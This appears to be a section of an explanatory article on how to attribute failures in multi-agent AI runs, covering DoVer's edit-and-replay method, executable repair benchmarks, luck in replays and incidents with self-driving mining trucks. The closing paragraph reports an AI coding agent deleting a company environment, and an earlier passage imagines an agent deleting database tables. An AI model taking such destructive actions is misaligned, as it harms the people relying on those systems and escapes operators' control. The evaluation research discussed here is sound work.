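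Overlapping faults, like those in ORCA-Bench, only partly solve the problem, because two faults that each break something amount to two incidents at once, while the shop had one outage that needed four conditions. To label that outage, a tester could create all four conditions, confirm that the checkout stays down for six hours, and then repeat the test four times, removing a different condition each time. Each condition whose removal prevents the long outage belongs on the list. This takes five runs instead of one, and the tester still has to think of the conditions beforehand.

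### Editing a failed run and replaying it

Annotators who look for a decisive error have to imagine the corrected run. Ma and colleagues, who doubted many of Who&When's labels, built a system called DoVer to try the correction out instead:

1. It splits the log of a failed run into attempts, with a new attempt wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. A language model suggests which step went wrong in each attempt, and why.
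3. The model turns this hypothesis into an edit, either to the plan or to an instruction that the managing agent gave another agent.
4. DoVer restores the run to the point just before the suspected step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.
5. It compares the new runs with the original one.

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed. It counts as refuted if fewer than two succeed and the agents carry out the edit in at least two replays without making much more progress than before. It counts as partly validated if the agents make clear progress but still fail. All other results are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

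| | AssistantBench | GAIA, all levels | GAIA, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited attempts | 72 | 99 | 63 |
| Replays that succeeded | 17.6% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| Validated | 11 | 16 | 22 |
| Partly validated | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Refuted | 10 | 21 | 15 |
| Inconclusive | 48 | 57 | 18 |

AssistantBench and GAIA are sets of tasks that mostly require searching the web. Ma and colleagues report that, on these tasks, replaying edited attempts turned 18–28% of failed attempts into successes and settled 30–60% of the hypotheses. The first figure is a share of attempts rather than whole runs, and a failed run contained 2.5 to 4 edited attempts on average. On mathematics problems, with different agent software, 49% of replays succeeded.

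One refuted hypothesis was that the run failed because the browsing agent had not found a data file with train passenger numbers. The agent had already opened the file. When DoVer told it to open the file, it did so, and the run failed again. A reader who saw only the log might have accepted the hypothesis.

A refutation is weaker evidence because it can occur even when the suspected step was wrong. The edit may have been a poor correction, or a second error may have been enough to make the run fail. If a team of agents gets both the hotel price and the flight price wrong, and either mistake alone puts the trip over budget, correcting only one will still leave it over budget. DoVer would then refute two true hypotheses.

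More than half of the 234 results were inconclusive. In one case, DoVer instructed the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues later added one and improved the handling of PDF files, and DoVer could then repair three runs that had been inconclusive. The missing tools were a cause of those failures, but a benchmark that has to attribute a failure to a step could not record that.

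### Running the agent's own patch

An agent that diagnoses failures in ordinary software can prove part of its diagnosis by fixing the program. *Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, introduces TraceRoot, a benchmark in which the agent reads the logs and edits the faulty source file. A program then reproduces the original situation to check whether the failure still occurs. No person or language model has to judge the agent's explanation, so an unexpected repair gets full credit if it works.

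Three models with reasoning turned on each repaired all five incidents. Three without it repaired one each, mainly because they never stopped investigating. Five incidents are too few to estimate a pass rate precisely. A model that repairs 55% of such incidents would have about a 5% chance of repairing all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

A patch can also stop a failure without removing its cause. If the shop's checkout used saved prices whenever the price table was missing, the failure would stop, but the agent could still delete tables. *MicroRemed* (2025) tests repairs on running services in a similar way, but gives the agent a diagnosis to start from, so its results measure how well the agent carries out a repair more than how well it finds the cause.

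### Other edits, luck and hindsight

A successful repair doesn't show that the repaired step was the only cause of the failure. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each fix the same run. In the shop's team of agents, testing only the planner's step would confirm that the planner was at fault but leave the coder and the operator unexamined.

Success may also be luck, because agents often behave differently when they repeat a task. DoVer's procedure has no replays without an edit for comparison. If such a replay succeeds with probability r, a useless edit will pass DoVer's test with probability

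3r²(1 − r) + r³

The last column of the table assumes that DoVer tries four useless edits on the same run and that their results are independent.

| Unedited replays that succeed | Chance that one useless edit passes | Chance that at least one of four passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 36% |
| 30% | 22% | 62% |

About 16% of DoVer's hypotheses passed on the first two sets of tasks, so it matters whether 3% or 10% would have passed by luck. Ma and colleagues did try two other methods, which let the agents or their model criticize the final answer and try again, but neither rescued any of 26 failed runs. This suggests that luck is not the whole explanation, but those methods continued from the end of the run, where recovery may be harder than in the middle. A fairer comparison would replay each run from the same step with and without the edit. For example, if 12 of 20 edited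 replays and 4 of 20 unedited ones succeeded, the edit would have raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points.

The test also can't show that the original decision was unreasonable, because the model that writes the edit is given a record of the failed run. Suppose, as in Nakayashiki's experiment, that an agent chooses the better of two tools and that tool happens to fail. Switching to the worse tool might well make the run succeed. DoVer would then validate the hypothesis that the choice of tool caused the failure. The hypothesis would be true, even though the agent chose correctly. A company that counted every validated hypothesis as an agent fault would therefore build outcome bias into its fault rate, even if it used no reviewers.

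### Failures that nobody can rerun

Replaying a run requires its exact state at the suspected step, including what each agent had read and which web pages were open. The published logs of Who&When contain only the agents' messages, so Ma and colleagues had to rerun the tasks and collect new failures. A company that wants to test repairs later has to save these states while its agents work.

Even good records may not be enough for accidents in the physical world. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) studies 12 incidents with self-driving mining trucks, each of which left a single recording of the drive. Its system of agents works from that recording because nobody can repeat the drive with the same load, road and weather. Engineers had since fixed the software, so the researchers could compare the agents' answers with the fix.

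In 10 of the 12 cases, the agents named the file that the engineers had changed. Two experts judged whether any of the agents' top three explanations was acceptable, given the fix. One expert accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in four. In three cases, neither accepted an explanation even though the agents had named the right file. The fix showed where the engineers had made the repair, but the experts still had to judge whether an explanation of the incident was right.

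Software outages fall in between. If AWS kept enough of the environment that Kiro deleted in December 2025, it could give the same version of Kiro the same request many times in an isolated copy, with broad permissions in some runs and narrow ones in others. This would show how often Kiro tries to delete the environment and how often the permissions stop it, though it would not recreate the customers or the engineers' response.
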